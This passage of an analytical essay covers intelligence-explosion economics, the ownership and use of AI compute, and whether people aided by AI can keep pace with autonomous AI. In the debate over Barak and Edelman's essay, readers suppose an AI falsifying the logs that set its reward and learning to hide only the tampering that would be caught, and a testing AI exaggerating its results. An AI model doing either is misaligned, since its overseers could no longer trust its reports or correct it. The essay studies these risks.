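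Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Their 2021 analysis supported a general factor and found that how group members worked together predicted this factor better than their skill did. The pooled sample is much larger than either critic's, though the team was partly reviewing its own earlier work. Organisation probably matters, but these were small groups, so the experiments can't show what happens when the number of collaborators grows from one thousand to two thousand.

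Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reports that over 50,000 people took part at least once in the chess match between Kasparov and "the World", and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Collaborating helped the team play far better than its best individual members. In a footnote, he adds that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum during the game, which weakens his win as evidence that large groups combine badly.

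Cities provide evidence on a larger scale. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities of different sizes and found that many outputs grow with population raised to a power somewhat above 1. For new patents in American metropolitan areas the power was 1.27, so a city twice as large produced about 2.4 times as many patents. That is close to the n log n rule and well below the fourfold increase under Metcalfe's law. Serious crime also grew faster than population.

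Part of the advantage of large cities may come from ambitious people moving there, which helps the city without making the country any more inventive. The measured advantage also depends on where researchers draw city boundaries. In 2015, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues redrew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in many ways and found that most indicators grew roughly in proportion to population.

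In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten much smaller societies, all on islands in Oceania, and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Malekula, the smallest with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, the largest with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tools, which works out to about a quarter more kinds for each doubling of population. Ten societies are a small sample, and good fishing tools may also have allowed populations to grow.

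More people seem to produce more inventions, and crowding them together may raise the output of each. But there is no sign in these studies that output grows exponentially with the number of people.

### The research equation

Economists who study growth ask how many new ideas a given amount of research produces. Their standard equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent λ measures how well effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if earlier ideas make later ones easier to find, and negative if the easy ideas go first and leave harder ones behind.

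To find the rate of steady growth, divide both sides by A. The left side becomes the growth rate of technology, g:

g = δ L^λ A^(φ − 1)

For g to stay constant, the right side must stay constant too. If research effort grows at rate n, then L^λ grows at rate λn, while A^(φ − 1) grows at rate (φ − 1)g. The two rates must cancel out, so λn + (φ − 1)g = 0, and therefore

g = λn/(1 − φ)

as long as φ is below 1. Technology can then grow exponentially for as long as research effort does. If effort stops growing, so does the exponential. With a fixed number of researchers and φ at 0, technology advances linearly, as Chollet says it does.

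If λ = 1 and φ = −2, the formula becomes g = n/3, so research effort must double three times for technology to double once. If effort grows by 1% a year, technology grows by about 0.33%. If effort doubles every year, n is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 69%, and technology grows at a continuous rate of about 23%.

Charles Jones proposed this kind of equation in 1995 to explain why productivity in the United States had not grown any faster even though the number of scientists and engineers doing research there had risen about fivefold since 1950. Earlier models, which in effect set φ to 1, predicted that productivity growth would speed up. In Jones's version, technology keeps growing at a constant rate only if research effort grows exponentially.

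Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry sustained this pace only by increasing its research effort to match. Thorstad gives similar examples from other fields. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates put φ at about −2, the value in the example above.

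Human history includes a long period of faster-than-exponential growth. Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that, for most of the last million years, better technology let the land feed more people, and more people had more ideas. The population's percentage growth rate was therefore roughly proportional to its size, which produced hyperbolic growth. This feedback loop weakened when people in richer societies began to have fewer children. Technology could still make each person more productive, but it no longer produced more people to do research.

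Networked human intelligence has compounded, but its growth depended on population growth. Wealthy countries have since kept research effort rising by training a larger share of their populations as researchers, and that share can't rise indefinitely.

### When AI does the research

AI could restore the loop that Kremer described, because better technology could again produce more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for their efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Research effort L is then proportional to compute, C, multiplied by A. Putting this into the research equation gives

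dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ + φ)

If compute stays fixed, this is the equation from the start of the section, with r equal to λ + φ. Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if λ + φ is greater than 1. Growth is exponential if the sum is 1 and slows down if it is lower.

With the values for the whole economy, λ + φ is −1, so efficiency would grow only with the square root of time, even with machines doing all the work. The result for semiconductors is very different. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over 43 years, or about 6.7% a year, while a doubling every two years is about 35% a year. Putting these rates into the steady-growth formula with λ = 1 gives a φ of about 0.8 and a sum of 1.8, well above the threshold. Ideas about chips became much harder to find, but each advance was so large that AI researchers running on the improved chips could more than make up for the added difficulty.

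This calculation leaves out the factories that AI researchers would also need, but it shows that falling research productivity alone cannot rule out an intelligence explosion. Whether one happens depends on how fast productivity falls compared with how much each discovery adds.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a restriction missing from the equation. An AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can begin work, so progress comes in steps. If every step takes at least a month, a year has at most twelve, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Growth can reach infinity only if the length of the steps shrinks toward zero quickly enough, which the paper describes as very unlikely. But growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, and even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

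### Thorstad's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but doubts that their growth would then keep accelerating for long enough to make the hypothesis true. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims of such extraordinary growth need correspondingly strong evidence.

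He expects ideas to become harder to find for AI researchers too, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself. He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Chips also face physical constraints, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in compute have brought roughly linear gains. A similar pattern would limit self-improvement, according to a post from Princeton University's CITP, a centre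 for technology policy. If the speed of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, a self-improving machine advances barely faster than linearly.

Thorstad's examples from games are weaker than they look because they use Elo ratings, in which linear gains mean exponentially better odds. The point about bottlenecks is much stronger, but it leaves open how soon they would limit progress. A limit that let AI research go ten times faster would rule out unlimited acceleration but still leave people very little time to react.

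Yudkowsky had answered arguments of this kind in 2013. He compared an AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. It grew if k was above 1 and died out if k was below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small share of the neutrons had not arrived late.

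For an AI, the corresponding number is the return on using its intelligence to become more intelligent. If the return is well below 1, improvements taper off. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually. If it is far above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, for example by rewriting its own software, the result is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expected high returns partly because human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. He also pointed out that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains.

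Yudkowsky agreed that science scales "extremely poorly" with the number of scientists, but thought most of the reasons were human ones, such as long schooling and wasteful bureaucracies. Machines that copy knowledge directly might avoid these losses, which would mean a higher λ in the research equation. This is a good reason not to apply human values of λ to AI. It is a weaker objection to Thorstad's claim about φ, since copying a researcher does not make the easy discoveries available again. Yudkowsky called his account of evolution "incredibly oversimplified" and presented the size of the return as an open problem.

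### Estimates for AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure something like Yudkowsky's k. They ask whether AI progress could accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Such acceleration requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1.

The first is the return to research, which equals λ/(1 − φ). Algorithms become three times as efficient each year, according to a 2024 estimate, so developers need a third of the compute to reach the same result. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. This is also the threshold for fully automated research, since λ/(1 − φ) is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1.

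The second number measures how much AI models improve when algorithms get better. Cunningham and colleagues get about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The third is how much each additional point on the index adds to research effort. Given the other two values, it has to be at least 15%.

Nobody has measured the third number directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but they think it is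 getting stronger.

The conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. They also list a 2026 estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is then about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below their 9%. With a 2025 estimate for small models, whose efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the threshold rises to about 42%. The older figures for research effort may also be out of date, since OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which analyses the same threshold, notes that existing tests still don't identify how a better AI researcher affects the productivity of later development.

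Even a real acceleration might stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think the abilities that improve algorithms could accelerate without the broader ones that raise economic output. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

### What follows for sharing

As long as people do the research, a larger and better-educated population produces more of it. This gives the owners of technology a reason to care about everyone else's schooling, health and access to tools. AI research already depends somewhat less on people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of developing a model.

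If AI does all the research and λ + φ is below 1, steady growth still needs a growing input, but that input is now compute. If compute grows at rate c, the same derivation as before gives

g = λc/(1 − λ − φ)

With λ = 1 and φ = −2, technology grows at half the rate of compute, and the number of people does not appear in the formula. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If research compute grew as fast, and AI needed no help from people or slow physical experiments, technology would improve by a factor of about 1.8 a year. If people did the research and their effort grew 1% a year, technology would improve by a third of one percent a year. These figures are illustrations, and compute can't grow at that pace for long.

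People could still slow the growth of compute. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. People could also share the research's discoveries, because one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent another's. But connecting another billion people to the network would no longer speed up the research, and whoever allocated the chips would decide which problems to research.

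## Who owns, rents and directs computing power today

A few large companies allocate most of the world's AI chips. No public register lists the owners, so the best figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry through company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories.

Epoch AI's estimates start from the revenue that chip makers publish, which it divides by the price of each type of chip to get the number sold. For example, a maker that took in $30 billion from a chip priced at $30,000 would have sold about a million of them. Epoch AI then converts the chips to H100-equivalents.

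The next step is to divide the chips among their buyers. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split this half among the companies and checks the result against their capital spending. It also allows for discounts. If large buyers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys

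(1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at one half and *d* at 10%, the result is about 1.06, which adds 6% to their count. Google and Amazon also design chips for themselves, and Epoch AI counts them as the owners of those.

### The largest owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of traceable compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An Epoch AI newsletter describes a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds, so the trend is more certain than the exact share.

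The series stops there because Epoch AI calculated the shares before the figures for early 2026 were final. The hyperscalers' share could have risen or fallen since. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the five companies' capital spending at $230 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier. But Nvidia told investors that other customers had led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

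Google owns the most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it has around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, almost 4 million of which come from its own TPU chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, about 850,000, and xAI about 550,000. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Smaller owners, mostly cloud companies, held roughly a sixth.

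Ownership is also more complicated than these numbers show. Outside investors own part of some data centres, including Colossus 2, and lenders may hold a claim on others. Lenders are becoming more important because Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in, according to Understanding AI.

### What the frontier labs use

Most frontier labs rent their chips or get them from a parent company, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates who uses chips separately from who owns them. The table gives its figures for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

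| Lab | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Some of these estimates are much better supported than others. The estimate for OpenAI uses the power capacity that the company published, and a separate calculation from its cloud bill gives a similar result of 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI, its main rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. An Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI considers some support for the memo.

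The figure for Google DeepMind involves a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Google has said that its cloud business gets around half of its machine-learning compute. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. DeepMind's share is then

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

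and 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.6 million. Meta's lab is similarly uncertain, because Meta also uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and does not publish the split.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world total, the total is about 20 million, and the five labs use about 30% of it.

This is probably too low, because the labs' figures count chips in operation, while the 20 million counts chips sold, which can take months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The labs' share would then be 38% or 51%. Epoch AI, using rougher figures, concluded that the five labs probably had less than half, which is consistent with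 the 38% but not the 51%.

The intervals in the table add uncertainty. Their lower ends sum to 4.3 million and their upper ends to 8.8 million, but the five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the total would probably lie between about 5.2 and 7.5 million, or 33% to 47% of 16 million. The likely range is somewhat wider because the errors are partly linked: the estimates for Google and Meta both rely on Nvidia's total sales.

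Between a third and a half is a large share for five organisations, but it means that at least half of the world's AI compute was probably used for other purposes, such as recommending videos, generating images, modelling proteins or running smaller developers' models.

### How quickly the labs' share could grow

Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that this could change within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and their compute was growing faster than everyone else's. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year.

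| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The share doubles in about two and a half years. It would pass 100% during the sixth year, so before then either the labs' growth has to slow or chip production has to grow faster. Epoch AI thinks production could keep up with a fourfold annual increase only if capital spending more than doubled every year. Spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so this would require AI to make the whole economy grow far faster.

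Figures from later in 2026 suggest that the labs' share is still growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. The world's stock of chips grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on Epoch AI's data. If both labs quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's stock kept growing at that rate, their combined share would rise from 20% to 80% in a little over three years.

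*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding AI compute. Supply could still catch up with demand. Epoch AI assumed that the hyperscalers' capital spending would grow by about 70% a year, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was 118% higher than a year before. Part of that increase may reflect higher prices, though, and new data centres take time to open.

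If the AI labs' share of computing power rises, they will mostly be renting it. Fewer companies would then decide what to run, but the hyperscalers would still own the chips and could refuse to renew the labs' contracts.

### Countries and suppliers

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, so customs records show where most of them go. From these records, Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that cites the same data, puts the annual American share at 60–63% between 2022 and 2024. China received about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because American export controls limit what it can buy and it relies on weaker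 chips.

That 10% is nearly twice the 5% that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies in its ownership data. Smuggling may explain the difference. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of export controls in 2024 and 2025. Including them would put China's share at the end of 2025 between 7% and 13%.

Other countries have far less. ABP Live, an Indian news site, puts India's share at 1.6%, though more than one in six of the world's people live there. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes more than 60 very large AI data centres that companies have built or are building, only three of them in China. Location matters because a government can tax, inspect or close a data centre on its territory, whoever owns it. A company can avoid some of this control by renting computing power abroad, and as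 of early 2026 American rules let Chinese companies do so.

The supply of new chips is more concentrated than their ownership. Nvidia provided about 65.5% of the compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, both for Nvidia and for its main American rivals. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. This memory and advanced packaging, rather than the processors themselves, limited production in 2025, according to Venkat Somala in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

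If one of these suppliers stopped selling, the chips already in data centres would keep running. But the world's computing power is growing so fast that control over supply soon affects the total too. If the total triples in a year, two-thirds of the computing power running at the end of that year will have been delivered during it.

No company or country can make an advanced AI chip alone, which gives some support to Vinding's view that no single agent could easily take over the world's technology. This dependence also means that any one of a few companies, or the governments that regulate them, can disrupt production for everyone else.

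### Publicly owned machines

Governments own some very powerful computers but relatively few AI chips. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the world's fastest supercomputer when it opened. It has 44,544 AMD processors, each about as fast as an Nvidia H100 at 8-bit operations. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and Isambard-AI in Britain has 5,448.

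These three machines together provide about 74,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of Colossus 1 and less than 0.4% of the world's 20 million. They are only a sample, but even if governments owned ten times as much, their share would be below 4%. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the performance of known AI supercomputers had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%.

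Larger public machines are coming. In October 2025 the American government announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents, but private fleets will also have grown by the time it opens.

Many governments support computing projects that they do not own. Nvidia calls this business "sovereign AI" and says it brought in 15% of data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Epoch AI notes that companies own most of these projects. In China, public and private ownership are harder to tell apart, because state-owned telecoms companies run large data centres and Epoch AI's figures do not separate them from private firms.

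Public machines also differ in who may use them. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, while Isambard-AI serves university researchers and others across Britain.

### What the figures leave out

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers dedicated AI chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves and chips from many smaller makers. It also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, though the total is growing so fast that old chips make up little of it. Chips in secret government systems would appear only as sales to unidentified buyers, if at all.

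Phones and personal computers are a much larger omission. The processor in an iPhone 15 Pro can perform up to 35 trillion simple operations a second on AI tasks, so about 57 of these phones match one H100 in theoretical peak speed. A billion of them would equal nearly 18 million H100s, almost as much computing power as all the AI chips in Epoch AI's data.

On this measure, people already own a great deal of computing power. But phones have little memory, run on batteries and exchange data slowly, so nobody can combine a billion of them to train or run a frontier model. Owners can run small models on their phones without anyone's permission, although Apple and Google control the operating systems.

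The choice of unit matters for data-centre chips too. Epoch AI has built a second index that estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can handle at once, based on its memory and connections to other chips as well as its raw speed. The world's capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 on this index in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6 in 8-bit operations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the capacity for agents but only 50% of the operations. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how well owners of many Blackwells can run AI agents. But when Epoch AI tested the index on a real model, one type of Blackwell system achieved only about half of the predicted output.

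### How widely people can use the machines

Far more people have access to AI than own the chips it runs on. Epoch AI estimates that around one billion people use OpenAI's products. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026).

The price of using an AI model of a given ability has fallen very quickly. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025 that using a model with a test score similar to the original GPT-3.5's cost $20 per million tokens, or fragments of text, in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. A small business can now afford work that would have been expensive even for a large one a few years ago.

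The newest AI abilities do not necessarily get cheaper, because their users compete for the same chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% during the year. Models can get cheaper even as chips get more expensive, because better algorithms and smaller models get more work out of each chip.

Each of OpenAI's billion users gets very little computing power. In 2025, the company used about half of its total to serve customers. If that half was about 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year, there was one for every 1,150 users. The other half went to the company's own research and development, which a few thousand employees direct.

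Open-weight models offer something closer to shared control. Their developers publish the models' internal numbers, so anyone can download a copy, change it and run it, and the developers cannot take that copy back. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), though the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

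Open-weight models still need chips to run. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least nine H100s, which cost $18 an hour at $2 each. A hospital or university could pay this and decide for itself what the model does, but it would probably rent the chips from a cloud company. It could not afford to run hundreds of thousands of copies, as a frontier lab can.

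### Why wide use leaves control narrow

A person who asks ChatGPT a question decides what some chips work on for a few seconds. OpenAI decides which model to use, which requests to refuse, how many questions each customer may ask and how much compute to keep for research. It can also close an account or withdraw a model. Users have no say in these decisions, and adding more users would not change that.

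Users have some influence because they can switch providers. No company has a monopoly. Even Google owns only a quarter of the world's AI compute, and at least five labs compete for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves in the same way by renting from several cloud companies. But switching works only if a rival has spare capacity, which was hard to find during the 2026 shortage.

Of the three meanings of "shared" in the first section, wide access fits present conditions best. But that access depends on the companies' consent, except where people run open-weight models on their own machines. Wide benefit is plausible but harder to establish, and the survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite shows little sign of it in firms so far.

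Common ownership of computing power barely exists, although millions of people own shares in the hyperscalers, often through their pensions, and so receive part of the profits. Few of them have any real say in how the companies use their chips. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold just over half of the votes at its parent company.

People, companies and states legally own all of these chips. The law does not recognise an AI system as the owner of anything, and people still sign the leases and the orders for new chips. Today's concentration of computing power therefore gives some people power over others, though company directors can leave more and more of the daily decisions to AI agents while their companies keep ownership of the chips.

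## Whether people equipped with AI can keep pace with AI acting on its own

Directors who leave decisions to AI agents still have those agents working for them. An AI that tried to outcompete humanity would therefore face people who have their own AIs working as engineers, analysts and security experts. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in 2022, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, that people with such help could keep pace with it.

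Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term from long-term goals. A goal is short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or software that has to pass certain tests. A company's ten-year strategy is long-term, because nobody can be confident it works until the company has tried it. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage.

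Barak and Edelman's main reason is that extra intelligence helps less as events become harder to predict. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does. For a day several months away, it is hardly more accurate than the seasonal average, however much computing power it uses. They expect the same to be true of business and politics, so an AI that could plan twenty moves ahead would waste most of the effort.

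They also cite data on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, but the executives earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

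Long-term planning is also hard to train. Suppose an AI gets a reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. Its chance of reaching the reward is

(1 − *p*)^*H*

If each step of a plan has an independent 1% chance of failing, the AI has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step plan but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing a 1,000-step plan, so it would almost never learn which of the longer plans succeed.

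Barak and Edelman conclude that people could lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than other AIs in several important fields. If AIs with short-term goals are nearly as good, countries and companies lose little by using only those.

### What readers objected

When Barak and Edelman posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, several readers rejected the inference from the Swedish scores. A chief executive also needs charisma, experience and luck, and few people have all of these and exceptional intelligence too. Suppose leadership depends equally on twelve independent traits, one of which is intelligence. Someone three standard deviations above average in leadership would typically be 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above average in each trait. That is almost exactly the Swedish figure, even though more intelligence always makes a better leader in this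 model, so the scores can't show that the benefits of intelligence run out.

Another reader objected that resources and technology accumulate over decades, so the distant future is partly predictable. Barak replied that simple rules capture most of what is predictable over long periods. He may be right, but if the best strategy is as simple as "acquire more computing power", success depends on who carries it out best, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very good at that kind of work.

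A third reader compared how much the human and AI chief executives could read. The head of Amazon might read 1,000 pages a day of reports that other people have condensed, while an AI could study the company's records directly. The human executive could leave that analysis to short-term AI tools. But if the tools' findings determine nearly every decision, the executive adds little, and the tools together amount to the long-term planner that Barak and Edelman wanted to do without.

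The most serious objection concerned supervision. One reader compared people supervising expert AIs to laypeople overseeing the senior engineers who are building Amazon, when those engineers care only about looking good that day. Barak answered that a company would give separate AIs separate, measurable goals. One would write code, and another would be rewarded for finding bugs. An AI that proposed a change would have to promise a result a manager could measure, such as a faster website, even if the manager couldn't follow the code.

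The reader agreed that companies would divide the work in this way, but pointed out that the testing AI would also exaggerate if it could get away with it. People usually trust experts because of their long records, and laypeople are poor at settling technical disputes between experts. Barak himself described a related difficulty that arises when developers train one model to score well with a second model that imitates human judgments. Human approval rises at first, but with too much training it falls while the scores from the second model keep rising.

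Short-term training might also produce long-term goals by accident. An AI might learn to falsify the logs that determine its reward, and the company might find out weeks later and train it to stop. The AI may then learn to leave the logs alone, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that someone would eventually notice, which would require it to care about what happens weeks ahead. Someone in the same discussion replied that companies would take the problem seriously, since falsified results would cost them money and an AI would struggle to hide every case.

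Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train reasoning models for mathematics and programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites a test by the research group METR in which Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which is near the upper limit of what METR could measure.

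Sixteen hours is far shorter than the years a corporate strategy takes. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, a model with even odds on a 16-hour task would complete a 160-hour task about once in 1,000 attempts. But the length of task AI can complete has been rising, and AI is also getting better at the judgments that link one task to the next. Anthropic compared its models' choice of the next step in a research session with the researcher's choice. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, and choosing a good next research step is much easier than running a company.

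### Human-computer teams in chess and elsewhere

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that play better than they do. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. In a 2005 tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in which position.

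Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a human and a computer consistently beat computers playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major advanced-chess tournament since AlphaZero appeared in 2017 and chess programs became much stronger, presumably because the human partner would no longer add anything. Correspondence chess, which allows players to use programs, has continued, but nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A person helps only if they are right more often than the program when the two disagree, which has become very rare.

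In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that had compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The teams usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever partner was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. If the two made their mistakes independently, at least one of them was right about

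1 − 0.45 × 0.27 = 88%

of the time. The team lost accuracy because people couldn't tell when to overrule the AI. In an experiment on identifying birds, by contrast, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

Human-AI teams generally did better than people alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people. Teams also did better at creating things, such as text, than at choosing between given options. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current AI. But if the pattern holds, a human partner will lower the result on more tasks as AI improves.

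Newer studies of scientific peer review are more encouraging. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals and found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only about 46% of the panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 20.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for two people. People were still useful because they noticed different things, which is a reason to value them even when they are less accurate on average.

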